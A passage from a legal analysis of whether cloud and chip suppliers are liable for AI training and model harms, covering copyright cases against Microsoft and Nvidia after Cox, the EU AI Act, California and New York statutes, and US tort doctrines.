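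Under the 1971 formula, this was a serious claim. Judge Stein had already allowed The New York Times's contributory claims to proceed on the theory that the defendants knew of the infringement and materially contributed to it. *Cox* abolished that theory, so the newspapers tried to replace it. In June, The Times asked in *The Times's Response to OpenAI's Motion for Judgment on the Pleadings* (2026) for permission to allege that Microsoft had induced OpenAI's infringement and given it services tailored to infringement. The public version redacts the details but still alleges that the "principal object" of certain services was to download copyrighted works and give OpenAI copies, which sounds more like collecting data than supplying chips.

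On 6 August, Judge Stein refused to let the newspapers add the new contributory infringement claim. He reasoned that they could have used both theories from the beginning, because *Cox* had not changed either one, and that adding them now would mean reopening evidence-gathering on Microsoft's intent and the purpose of its services. He also permanently dismissed the newspapers' claims that OpenAI and Microsoft had contributed to infringement by users of their products. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* reproduces the orders. Microsoft then asked the newspapers to drop their remaining contributory claims against it, and The Times and the Daily News group did so.

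The August ruling is therefore a smaller victory for compute suppliers than it looks. Stein decided that the newspapers were too late, without deciding whether a supplier that builds a supercomputer for one developer can be liable for inducing infringement or tailoring its service to it.

The authors refused to withdraw and argue that their complaint already describes a tailored service. In September, Microsoft asked Stein to dismiss their claim for good, which could force him to answer the question he avoided in August. The authors were still pressing the claim in late October.

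### Is a machine built for one customer built for infringement?

In their complaint, the authors call the system "bespoke", "specialized" and "tailored", and cite Microsoft's own public description of it as designed specifically to train OpenAI's models. In ordinary English, we could call that a tailored service.

Microsoft replies that under *Cox* a service is tailored to infringement only when it has no other use, however closely it fits one customer's needs. Microsoft tailored its machines to training large language models, and the authors do not allege that all such training infringes. They say in their complaint that OpenAI could have trained on public-domain works or paid for licences. OpenAI could have done either on the same supercomputer.

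This argument is a strong reading of the test. A chip multiplies numbers in the same way whether they represent pirated books or public-domain ones. OpenAI's supercomputer would work just as well for a developer with a fully licensed dataset, which suggests that it isn't tailored to infringement. One cloud company in the FTC study reasoned that it could resell a partner's infrastructure, which assumes that the infrastructure would also work for other customers.

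The authors have a better reply than the word "bespoke". On the day Microsoft argued that OpenAI could have used the machines for lawful training, it also filed a fair-use brief arguing that only the internet can supply enough varied text for a general-purpose model, that developers would need works by millions of scattered authors, and that requiring licences would be an enormous barrier to innovation. If all this is true, training a frontier model only on licensed and public-domain text may not be a "commercially significant" use, because it might not justify spending billions of dollars on a supercomputer.

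Even so, this reply probably fails. The machines have many other uses, from training smaller models on licensed data to simulating proteins, and *Sony* protects a product that could be used lawfully, even if most of its actual use is unlawful. The authors would have to persuade Stein to define the service very narrowly, as training OpenAI's models on the data OpenAI chose. Almost any product would look tailored to infringement if courts defined it by one customer's infringing use.

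Inducement would be no easier for the authors to prove, because they would need to show that Microsoft took specific steps to encourage infringement. Microsoft says the complaint describes investment, system design, testing, maintenance and engineering support, but never alleges that the company urged OpenAI to infringe. Helping a partner train a model is different from encouraging it to use stolen books. An email in which a provider's engineer recommended a pirate library would be evidence of such encouragement.

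Uncertainty about whether training is fair use may also protect suppliers. Ochoa explains that in patent law, a company that induces infringement is liable only if it knew that the acts it encouraged were infringing or deliberately avoided finding out. The Supreme Court says that contributory copyright infringement follows patent law. If courts also apply this knowledge requirement to copyright, a supplier that honestly believed training was fair use could argue that it never intended anyone to infringe.

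### Why Nvidia's scripts were different

Nvidia lost a similar argument in California, where the claim was based on its software rather than its chips. In *Nazemian v. Nvidia*, three authors sued over NeMo Megatron, Nvidia's software for building language models. They allege that it included small programs that automatically downloaded a collection of text called The Pile and prepared it for training. The Pile included the dataset of 196,640 books mentioned above.

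In a brief filed nine days after *Cox*, NVIDIA (2026) presented the software as a general-purpose tool, like Cox's internet service, that people could use for licensed text, speech recognition or biomolecular research. The company said the download function was optional and a user had to modify the script to switch it on. It added that the authors had not identified any customer who had downloaded The Pile with the software, and warned that the authors' theory could make suppliers of "cloud platforms, compilers, or data tools" liable for whatever their users did.

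On 5 May 2026, Judge Jon Tigar let the contributory claim proceed on both routes that *Cox* left open. Loeb & Loeb's *Nazemian v. NVIDIA Corporation* summarises his reasoning. On tailoring, he considered the scripts alone, not the whole package, and the plaintiffs had alleged that the scripts had no purpose except to speed up infringement. On inducement, he held that writing and distributing code to fetch copyrighted files can itself be active encouragement of infringement, of which advertising is only one example.

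Unlike a chip, a script of this kind specifies what to copy. Whoever writes it has to choose a collection and include its location. According to the authors, Nvidia had also trained its own models on The Pile and so knew what the collection contained. A chip designer does not choose any training material, and usually finishes the chip years before a customer picks a dataset. If nobody could train on The Pile again, the alleged scripts would have nothing to fetch, but the chips would be as useful as before.

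The ruling is provisional because Tigar had to assume that the authors' allegations were true, and the evidence may turn out to be less favourable to them. The Pile combined 22 collections, including Wikipedia and scientific papers, and the disputed books made up only about an eighth of it. A researcher who wanted the other parts might have had a lawful reason to run the script. Nvidia also says that its tool works with any dataset. If so, the outcome may depend on whether a court examines the software package, the script or the single line that points to The Pile. A final answer is some way off. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World, Tigar will not hear arguments until August 2027 on whether the case can proceed as a class action.

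Cloud companies may still be liable, because few of them supply only hardware. Most also offer sample code, ready-made training software and links to popular datasets to get customers started. A tutorial that loads Wikipedia creates no problem, but one that loads a well-known collection of pirated novels could expose the company to a claim that supplying chips alone would never support.

### Control and profit

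*Cox* did not change vicarious liability. That is the more natural claim against a supplier with real power over its customer, because the plaintiff doesn't have to prove that the supplier intended the infringement or even knew about it. The traditional example is a dance hall owner who hires a band that plays songs without permission. The owner is liable because the owner can tell the band to stop and earns money from the audience the songs attract.

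The Fourth Circuit rejected the claim against Cox. It held that Cox did not profit directly from its subscribers' infringement, because it charged them a flat monthly fee no matter what they did online. The Supreme Court declined to review that part of the decision.

In the Nvidia case, Judge Tigar dismissed the vicarious claim but allowed the authors to try again. They had shown that Nvidia controlled its own tools, but not that it could stop customers from obtaining or using the books. They also had not shown that access to The Pile was a "draw", meaning something that attracted customers to Nvidia.

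A cloud provider has much more control than Nvidia had, because it can suspend a customer's whole account. But it usually can't tell which of the customer's work infringes copyright, and courts have not settled whether the power to suspend an account is enough control to make the provider liable. Napster had much more precise control in its 2001 case, because it could search its own index for infringing songs and bar the people who shared them.

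Profit is the harder element to prove against a rental cloud, since an hour of chip time costs the same whatever the customer trains on. Pirated books do add to the bill, because a larger dataset takes longer to process, but the amount is small. If each of the 196,640 books contains 100,000 tokens, they total about 20 billion tokens. According to Microsoft's fair-use brief, large training sets had reached roughly 18 trillion tokens by late 2024. The books would be about 0.11% of such a set, and if every token costs the same to process, they would add about $110,000 to a $100 million bill. A provider that would have won the contract anyway can fairly say that piracy did not draw the customer in.

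A partner that shares in the developer's success has a weaker defence. In 1963, the appeals court whose decisions bind Judge Stein held a department store chain liable for bootleg records sold by another company that ran its record counters. The chain had not known about the bootlegs, but it was liable because it had the power to supervise the counters and took a percentage of their sales. The court distinguished the chain from a landlord who collects a fixed rent and has no say in the tenant's business.

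A plain rental cloud resembles the landlord. Microsoft, Amazon and Google, in the partnerships that the FTC studied, look more like the department stores, to the extent that they shared in the developer's revenue and had a say in its decisions. PayAuthors' *Authors ask the court to deny Microsoft summary judgment* (2026) summarises a brief, filed on 24 October, in which the authors made a vicarious liability claim against Microsoft. The Times also alleged in its original complaint that Microsoft "controlled, directed, and profited from the infringement".

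Microsoft can answer that its profits come from the whole model, not from any particular books. In its fair-use brief, it points out that a single author's work supplies only a tiny fraction of the training tokens. The authors and newspapers contend that their writing is worth more for training than most other text. Proving this would help them connect Microsoft's profits to the copying. They would also have to show that Microsoft had the right and practical ability to stop OpenAI from using the books, which depends on the terms of the partnership. Of the secondary claims that survive *Cox*, this one seems the most threatening to a bespoke partner.

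### When the supplier also provides the data

Compute suppliers face more legal risk when they handle the copyrighted material themselves, because they may then be direct infringers. If so, *Cox* doesn't apply, and the plaintiff doesn't need to show knowledge, intent or control.

Microsoft gave OpenAI parts of the Bing index, the store of web pages behind its search engine, and says it did so at OpenAI's request. According to PayAuthors' *News publishers' summary-judgment brief alleges Microsoft sold OpenAI a copy* (2026), the news publishers allege that Microsoft sold OpenAI a copy of the index and secretly ran a crawler, a program that collects web pages, on OpenAI's behalf.

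The authors argue that Microsoft directly infringed by distributing copies of their books to OpenAI in return for something of value. Microsoft says the evidence that the index contained their books is inconclusive. By its account, the authors' expert claimed to have found eight of their works in an earlier transfer and 24 in a later one, while the authors are asserting rights in 194. Microsoft also wants the court to treat the transfer as one step in training, so that fair use would excuse it along with the rest of the process. The authors reply that the court should judge the transfer separately, and that handing over complete, unaltered copies is not transformative.

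The parties also disagree about pirated books. PayAuthors' *Microsoft asks the court to deny the authors summary judgment* (2026) reports Microsoft's position that only OpenAI downloaded from pirate collections. The authors point to Microsoft's statements to shareholders in 2024 and 2025 that it does not train on data from sites on an official American list of notorious markets. The list has long included Library Genesis, one of the collections that OpenAI used. These statements could embarrass Microsoft, but they would not prove that it copied anything.

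Nvidia faces direct claims over models that it trained itself, including Megatron 345M. The authors' lawyers at Susman Godfrey say the complaint also accuses Nvidia of downloading books from Anna's Archive, another pirate library. Judge Tigar declined to dismiss the direct claims. On these claims, Nvidia is in the same legal position as any other model developer, even though it designs chips.

### What a fair-use ruling would change

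If OpenAI's training was fair use, it did not infringe, and no supplier can be secondarily liable for it. Microsoft makes this point in a footnote to its fair-use brief, as an independent reason to reject the authors' contributory claim. The same reasoning would defeat the vicarious claim. A fair-use ruling would also strengthen suppliers' position under *Sony*, because training on copyrighted text would become a substantial noninfringing use, as recording programmes to watch later was for the Betamax.

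A more limited ruling could leave part of the dispute unresolved. Two California judges found in 2025 that training a language model is highly transformative, which favours fair use. One of them, in a case against Anthropic, suggested that downloading books from pirate sites might be unlawful whatever the downloader planned to do with them. If Stein made the same distinction, OpenAI could win on training and lose on downloading. Microsoft's supercomputer would then matter much less, since downloading books needs only an internet connection and some storage.

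Even if the court ruled against OpenAI, the authors could hold Microsoft liable only by proving inducement, tailoring or vicarious liability, or by winning their direct claim over the Bing index. According to the Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026), both sides had finished their written arguments by 24 November, and the court had not yet scheduled a hearing.

### Britain and the European Union

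Copyright is territorial, so the location of the data center can decide a case. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI in London over the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty claimed that training on its photographs infringed its British copyrights, but dropped this claim during the trial because it had no evidence that anyone had trained the model in Britain. In November 2025, the High Court also rejected Getty's argument that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had imported into the country. The judge accepted that something intangible, such as a model, could in principle be an infringing copy, but found that Stable Diffusion's weights did not store or reproduce the photographs. She later gave Getty permission to appeal on this point.

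If Stability had rented machines in a British data center, Getty could have pursued its training claim, and the company that supplied the machines might have faced a claim too. But British law would probably protect a cloud provider that only rented out machines. In 1988, the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that Amstrad had not "authorised" infringement by selling a cassette recorder that copied tapes at double speed. The recorder let buyers copy music, and Amstrad advertised that function, but the company had not claimed to give them the right to do so.

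A provider that builds custom systems with a developer might face a greater risk of liability in Britain than in America. British courts can hold two parties jointly liable if they pursue a common design and one of them infringes in carrying it out. The helper must make more than a trivial contribution and know the essential facts that make the act unlawful. A provider could meet these conditions if it plans a model with a developer, builds the machines for it and knows that the developer is copying books without permission, even if it doesn't urge anyone to infringe or supply anything tailored to infringement.

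In the European Union, liability for helping someone else make copies depends largely on national law. But EU law requires member states to let copyright owners seek injunctions against intermediaries whose services others use to infringe, even if the intermediary has done nothing wrong. If courts apply this rule to training, they could order a cloud company that owes no damages to cut off a developer.

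EU law also differs on whether the developer has infringed, because it has specific exceptions for text and data mining instead of fair use. A commercial developer may copy works it can lawfully access unless the owner has reserved the right, for example in a machine-readable notice on a website. A provider cannot check whether its customer respected those notices if it cannot see the training data.

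## Who answers under AI statutes and tort law when a released model causes harm?

AI statutes put their duties on whoever develops a model and releases it. A company that only sells compute has almost no duties under the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act. None of these laws gives an injured person a claim for compensation, so a victim who wants money from the compute provider has to sue under tort law. American tort law protects a provider well if it only rents out computing power. A provider in a custom partnership with the developer is more exposed to liability, because it may help design, test or release the model.

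### Who is a "provider" under the AI Act?

The AI Act's definition of "provider" usually excludes a compute provider. Under the definition on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, the provider of a general-purpose model is whoever develops it, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. This applies even if the model is free or the company is based outside the EU. A general-purpose model is one that can competently do many different tasks. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) generally counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video.

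A cloud company that rents chips to a developer doesn't develop the model or market it. In a comparable example from the guidelines, a developer uploads its model to an online repository run by another company, and only the developer counts as the provider. The repository is much more directly involved in releasing the model than the cloud company is, so the cloud company should be even less likely to count as the provider.

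A bespoke partner could become a provider by commissioning a model. If company A has company B develop a model on its behalf and A puts it on the market, A is the provider. *Microsoft tells court Copilot rarely copies books* (Constantin, 2026) describes Microsoft's sale of GPT-6 Astra through its Foundry service. That sale does not seem to fit this example, because OpenAI developed the model and it carries OpenAI's name. If a consortium builds a model, the Commission usually treats the coordinator as the provider. A university that lends a consortium its cluster could therefore take on a provider's duties if it also coordinates the project.

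The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning that they are among the most advanced and could do large-scale damage to public health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the law presumes that a model is this advanced if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. Unless the developer rebuts that presumption, it must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect both the model and its physical infrastructure from attack. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since 2 August 2026, according to its *General FAQ*.

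A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The guidelines expect the developer to estimate the total compute before a large run starts, because it has to reserve the compute in advance. The 30-day run on 10,000 H100s described earlier would slightly exceed the threshold. The cloud company could predict this from the developer's order, but the Act doesn't require it to tell anyone.

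The security duty affects compute providers indirectly. A developer that rents its machines can protect the physical infrastructure only with the provider's help, so it needs security commitments in the rental contract. If the provider breaks them, the developer can sue for breach of contract, but the Commission would bring any case against the developer.

### When does fine-tuning make someone a provider?

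Someone who fine-tunes another company's model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the change is significant. As a rule of thumb, the Commission treats a change as significant if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the fine-tuner can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other general-purpose model.

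Few modifications come close to the one-third threshold. Eight H100s running for a week at 40% utilisation perform about 1.9 × 10²¹ operations, roughly 1/1,700 of the threshold for a systemic-risk model. That much compute may be enough to strip a model's safeguards, so a person could make a model much more dangerous without becoming its provider. The Commission leaves some room to treat such a person as a provider, because the one-third figure is only indicative and the underlying test includes a significant change in systemic risk. The guidelines are also not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

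The Commission justifies the threshold on the grounds that the original developer can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk. This implies that a developer of a systemic-risk model should account for smaller modifications in its risk assessment. Either way, the company that rented out the eight chips has no duty under these rules.

### What does Article 25 require of suppliers?

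Article 25 of the EU AI Act comes closest to covering compute sellers. It concerns high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, policing or critical infrastructure. The amended text, on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, requires a written agreement between the provider of such a system and any third party that supplies "tools, services, components, or processes that are used or integrated in" it. The agreement must set out the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers that publish free and open-source tools are exempt, unless they supply a general-purpose model.

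It is unclear whether renting out chips for training is a "service" in this sense. The Act's recitals (explanatory notes) support either reading. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 88* page quotes a reference to tools and services supplied for purposes "including the model training", which seems to include compute. But the same sentence describes things that the system's provider incorporates into the system, and a rented chip does not become part of the trained model.

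Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, treats a cloud company as an input supplier when it hosts models and offers tools for improving their output, which is more than renting out machines. He warns against turning the high-risk rules into general requirements for everyone who supplies AI inputs, and thinks suppliers might withhold their products if the duties seem uncertain or excessive. His paper comes from CERRE, a think tank whose members include Microsoft, but the concern is reasonable. The Commission has planned guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain, according to *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, and these could settle what duties suppliers have.

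Even on the broadest reading, Article 25 would require little of a compute seller. The seller might have to tell a customer how it secures its machines and which logs it keeps, but it would not have to inspect the customer's model or compensate anyone the model harmed. It could take on a provider's full duties only if it did more, such as putting its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifying one. The EU has also postponed the high-risk rules. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, systems in areas such as employment and law enforcement now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, instead of August 2026.

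### California and New York

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026, regulates "frontier developers". The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier developer as a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of," a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. Frontier developers must publish basic information about each new model and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days.

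Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures. A developer has to explain whether and how it manages the risk.

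A compute seller does not train its customer's model, and it does not "initiate" training in any ordinary sense just because its software starts a job at the customer's command. A partner that commissions a model and sends engineers to help train it is harder to classify. Investment alone would rarely matter, because the revenue test counts a developer's affiliates only if they are under common control, and a minority stake does not usually give an investor control.

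Only California's attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53, and these are capped at $1 million per violation. But the law leaves other legal remedies intact, so it does not block a tort claim against the developer or its suppliers.

New York's RAISE Act uses nearly the same definitions. The governor signed the original in December 2025 and the final, amended version in March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The Act does not give victims a right to sue.

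A company that only sells compute falls outside this law too, but parts of the amended text, published by the New York State Senate, could still matter to compute providers. A privately held large developer must name every owner with a stake of at least 5%, so a cloud company with that large a stake in its customer would be disclosed to the state. The Act also preserves a large developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for a disaster. The developer could blame its compute provider, but it would still need another law under which the provider was at fault. The Act exempts academic research at New York's accredited universities and the Empire AI consortium, which runs shared computing for researchers, even if these institutions train a frontier model themselves.

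Both state laws face opposition from the federal government. DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes a December 2025 executive order that directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome. The order doesn't overturn either law, which would take a court ruling or an act of Congress.

Some proposed laws would apply directly to compute sellers. One approach is to require sellers to check their customers. Another is to extend export controls to remote use of chips, as the Remote Access Security Act, which the US House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would do. The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill introduced in September 2025, would let victims bring federal product-liability claims, but it is aimed at companies that develop or deploy AI systems, not at those that only rent chips to developers.

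### Aiding and abetting

A person who knowingly helps someone else commit a wrong can be liable for the harm. The US Supreme Court has recently made this difficult to prove against companies that serve the general public.

*Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) arose from an ISIS attack that killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub. Relatives of one victim sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a federal anti-terrorism law for aiding and abetting ISIS. They argued that the companies knew ISIS was using their platforms to recruit and raise money, did too little to remove it, and recommended its posts to users. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim because aiding and abetting requires conscious and culpable participation in the wrongdoing, and the companies had treated ISIS much like any other user. Justice Thomas compared them to phone and email companies, which do not become accomplices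 just because criminals use their services.

The Court took its test from a 1983 case about a woman who lived with a burglar for years and kept the accounts for his trade in stolen goods. When he killed a man during a burglary, a court held her liable for the death, although she wasn't there and hadn't planned it. The test requires that the person who received the help committed a wrong, that the helper was generally aware of playing a part in something illegal, and that the help was knowing and substantial. Courts weigh the last two requirements together, so a defendant who gave a great deal of help may be liable on weaker evidence of knowledge.

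Compute providers give developers enormous help, but a provider is liable for aiding a wrong only if it knew it was assisting one. Training a model is normally lawful, and publishing one usually is too. If the developer did nothing wrongful, the provider can't have aided a wrong by the developer. A plaintiff would then have to argue that the provider aided the criminal who later downloaded the model, with whom the provider never dealt.

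*Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025) dealt with suppliers one step further back. Mexico accused American gunmakers of aiding rogue dealers whose guns ended up with drug cartels. A federal law shields gunmakers from most suits over the criminal use of guns, except when they knowingly break gun-sale laws, so Mexico tried to show that they were accomplices to the dealers' illegal sales. The Court unanimously found the complaint inadequate. Justice Kagan accepted that the gunmakers may have known that some dealers broke the law. But Mexico hadn't identified particular illegal sales that they had deliberately assisted, and mere indifference to misuse doesn't make a supplier an accomplice.

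She contrasted the gunmakers with a drug company convicted in a 1943 case. That company had sold a small-town doctor far more morphine than any lawful practice could need, and had encouraged bulk orders. A cloud company would be in a similar position if it offered volume discounts to a customer it knew was a ransomware gang. A cloud company that knows only that a few of its thousands of customers must be training harmful models looks more like the gunmakers.

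Both decisions interpret federal statutes, so state courts can still apply their own tort law differently. But the Supreme Court relied on general common-law principles, which state courts also use, and it took an equally narrow view of copyright liability in *Cox*.

### Negligent entrustment

A person who lends a car to a drunk friend can be liable if the friend crashes. This is called negligent entrustment, and it applies when someone supplies a thing to a person they know, or have reason to know, is likely to use it dangerously. The supplier does not have to share that person's purpose. In 1997, Florida's highest court held that a shop that sold a rifle to a visibly drunk man could be liable on this basis to his former girlfriend, whom he then shot.

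"Reason to know" is easier for a plaintiff to prove than actual knowledge. It requires a supplier to draw the obvious conclusion from facts it already has, but not to investigate further. Suppose a provider closes an account because the customer was training a model to write ransomware, and a week later rents chips to a customer with the same bank card and job files. The provider may not actually know that both accounts belong to the same person, but it has reason to know.

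The rule fits cloud rentals awkwardly because the customer never takes possession of the chips. But this helps the plaintiff in one respect, because some courts won't apply the rule to sellers, who give up control of what they sell. A cloud company keeps control of its chips throughout the rental, so it is more like someone who lends a car and can take it back.

The rule works best when the customer is the dangerous person. If a respectable start-up rents the chips and a stranger later misuses the start-up's open-weight model, the rule is a poor fit because the provider never entrusted anything to the stranger. It also generally covers physical harm, so a business that lost only money would struggle to use it.

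### Makers of general-purpose components

Product-liability law makes the manufacturer of a defective product pay for the injuries it causes, but it protects companies that supply ordinary parts. The standard rule comes from the American Law Institute's *Restatement*, an influential summary of American law. A component supplier is liable if the component is itself defective and causes the harm, or if the supplier plays a substantial part in integrating the component into the final product's design and this makes the product defective. Otherwise the supplier can leave the safety of the finished product to the buyer, because a company that makes valves, for example, can't be an expert on every machine that contains one.

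Under the commentary to this rule, a supplier does not become responsible for the final design just by building a part to the buyer's specifications or giving technical advice about it. In a 1996 case, New Jersey's highest court protected from liability a company that had built a metal tank to order for a coffee-processing plant. The tank lacked safety devices, and its overflow burned a worker. But the tank was harmless until others installed it in a larger system, and they were responsible for adding the devices. The commentary helps a cloud company that builds a supercomputer to a developer's specifications, because the supercomputer is at least as far from the final design as the tank was.

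Compute may not be a component, because a trained model contains no part of the chips that trained it, whereas a valve remains in the finished machine. It would be odd to treat a compute provider more harshly than a component supplier, just as it would be odd to treat the owner of the oven that baked a loaf of bread more harshly than the miller whose flour is in it.

A partner loses this protection if it works on the model itself. A Florida case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, came close to testing this. A mother sued the start-up over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become deeply attached to a chatbot on its Character.AI app. She also sued Google. The start-up's founders had developed their chatbot technology there, and Google later supplied the start-up with cloud services and chips. In May 2025, a federal judge refused to dismiss claims that Google had aided and abetted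 the start-up and was liable as a component maker.

On the aiding claim, the judge pointed to allegations that Google knew of the dangers from its own earlier work and supplied computing the start-up needed. The component claim depended on an allegation that Google helped integrate its own language model into the app. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. The ruling is preliminary, but it suggests that compute can count as substantial assistance when the supplier also knows what is wrong with the product. A provider that only rents out computing would rarely know that.

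### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers strictly liable, but the victim must still prove that the product was defective and caused the damage. It expressly treats software as a product, including AI systems and software accessed through the cloud. When a case is so technical that proof would be excessively difficult, a court can presume that the product was defective, that the defect caused the damage, or both.

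The maker of a defective component is also liable if the manufacturer included the component and it made the whole product defective. A component can be a physical or digital item, or a "related service". The directive defines a related service as a digital service integrated into or connected with a product that could not perform one of its functions without it. One example is the live traffic data in a car's navigation system.

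Renting out compute for training does not seem to count as a related service. The training service has ended by the time the model reaches the market, and the model works without it. The service is also not "integrated into" the model or connected with it. A cloud company that runs the finished model could be supplying a related service, because a chatbot stops working if the company's servers do, although internet access does not count as one. Even then, the company would be liable as a component maker only if its own service was defective, for example because a security failure let attackers tamper with the model. Component makers also have a defence if the fault lies in the design of the finished product.

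The directive also doesn't cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which would protect a hobbyist but perhaps not a start-up that gives away a model to attract paying customers. Only individuals can claim, and only for certain kinds of loss, such as injury and damage to private property. It is unclear whether a model is "defective" when it does exactly what a criminal asks. A product is defective if it doesn't offer the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts have yet to decide what that means for a general-purpose model.

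The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made ordinary negligence claims over AI easier to prove. It abandoned the proposal in 2025, so national law still governs those claims.

### A claim after a hospital attack

The earlier example of the start-up whose open-weight model helped a criminal shut down a hospital shows how these rules work together. Suppose the start-up rented 2,000 H100s for three months, the hospital is American, and a patient suffers lasting injury because surgeons have to postpone an operation. The hospital and the patient both sue the cloud company for negligence.

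At 40% utilisation over 90 days, the run used about 6.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This is below the EU's threshold for presumed systemic risk and about a sixteenth of the California and New York threshold. Unless the Commission had designated the model as a systemic risk, not even the start-up would have had to test it for dangerous abilities under these laws. The plaintiffs therefore can't cite a breach of a safety statute as evidence of carelessness.

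The plaintiffs first have to show that the cloud company owed them a duty of care. American law generally does not require anyone to control another person's behaviour without a special relationship, such as that between a hospital and its patient. The plaintiffs would reply that they are suing over the company's own act of supplying the chips. New York's highest court rejected a similar argument in 2001, when shooting victims sued gunmakers for careless marketing. It found the connection between the makers, the criminals and the victims too remote, and worried about liability to an enormous number of people. A plain rental cloud has an even stronger defence, since its product is less dangerous than a gun and further from the crime. Courts also often refuse to recognise a duty to prevent purely financial losses, which is a further obstacle for the hospital but not for the patient, who was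 physically injured.

A bespoke partner may have created a duty by its own actions. Someone who takes on a task that protects other people can be liable for doing it carelessly, at least if this increases the danger or others rely on the work. Microsoft and OpenAI, for instance, set up a joint safety board to review powerful models before release. If a partner's reviewers approved a model after ignoring test results showing it could write effective malware, the patient could argue that the partner had taken on the job of checking and done it carelessly. A partner that never reviews anything avoids this argument, which gives partners a reason not to review models.

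Whether the harm was foreseeable depends on how specifically the company had to foresee it. Any cloud company can foresee that somebody will misuse some model. But a company that only rents out computing power has no particular reason to expect that this customer's model will be used to attack a hospital, and may not even know that the customer intends to publish the weights. For a partner with access to test results and release plans, an attack on some hospital or company would be an obvious danger if it knew that the model wrote working malware and that the developer was about to publish the weights.

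The plaintiffs must also prove that the harm would probably not have happened if the cloud company had acted properly. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a refusal would have stopped the start-up from training the model, because other clouds have chips to spare, and a 50% chance that the criminal would have failed without this model. The chance that a refusal would have prevented the attack is then 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%, which is well below the "more likely than not" standard. If the provider is a partner that the developer could hardly replace, the first figure might be 90%, but the result is still 45%. To win, the plaintiffs would need evidence that the criminal depended on this model, such as logs showing that he had failed with others.

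Finally, after the cloud company supplied the chips, the start-up freely chose to publish the model and the criminal freely chose to attack. A deliberate crime often breaks the chain of legal responsibility, but not when the defendant's conduct was careless because it risked that very crime. A locksmith who gives a stranger the keys to someone's house can't escape liability by blaming the burglar. A cloud company that only rented out chips wasn't guarding against any particular danger, so the crime would probably break the chain. A partner that approved the release despite clear warnings about malware is much more like the locksmith.

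The claim against a cloud provider that only rents out compute would probably fail at the first step, and it has serious problems at every later one. A claim against a bespoke partner could succeed if the partner knew about a specific danger, had a say in the release and let it go ahead. The evidence for this would come from the partner's role in testing and approving the model. Its supply of chips would mainly help to show that it could have stopped the project.

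### Should liability reach further?

Some scholars want the law to hold suppliers liable more often. Lichtman and Posner argued in *Holding Internet Service Providers Accountable* (2006) that internet providers should bear some liability when their subscribers spread computer viruses, because virus writers are often anonymous or too poor to pay, while the provider can detect and interrupt the attack. The point about wrongdoers who can't be found or can't pay applies well to open-weight models. The point about detection and interruption applies less well to compute, because a cloud company usually can't tell what a model will do and can no longer intervene by the time of the attack.

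*Artificial Intelligence as a Service* (Cobbe and Singh, 2021) criticises cloud companies for using standard contracts to shift responsibility to customers while keeping much of the control. It is about companies that sell access to ready-made models, which customers can't inspect or change. When customers use a cloud company's compute to train their own models, the positions are nearly reversed, because the customer makes the design decisions and the cloud company can't see them.

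*General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) allocates duties along the supply chain according to principles that include control, foreseeability and benefit. On these criteria, a cloud provider that only rents out machines has a weak connection to the model, because it can switch off the machines but can't shape the model, can foresee little, and earns the same fee whatever the customer trains. A partner that helps with testing and takes a share of revenue has a much stronger connection.

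Volokh (2014), in *Tort Law vs. Privacy*, warned that when courts make businesses liable for failing to prevent other people's crimes, they push those businesses to watch their customers. He thought judges should often leave such decisions to legislatures. This objection to liability is especially strong for compute providers. Cloud companies promise not to read their customers' data, and a court that held one liable for failing to notice a dangerous model would in effect be telling the whole industry to inspect that data. A legislature could instead limit the duty to very large training runs, or to facts a provider can learn without reading the customer's files.

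## Do the safe harbors for internet intermediaries cover the training of models?

Safe harbors protect a cloud company fairly well when it stores a customer's files, but probably not when it runs the customer's training job. Legislators designed them for companies that carry, store or publish other people's information. Training is a computation on that information, and the wording of the statutes mostly doesn't cover it. The finished weights are a file, so the safe harbors fit hosting them better. No court appears to have applied any of the main safe harbors to a rented training run.

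### The bargain

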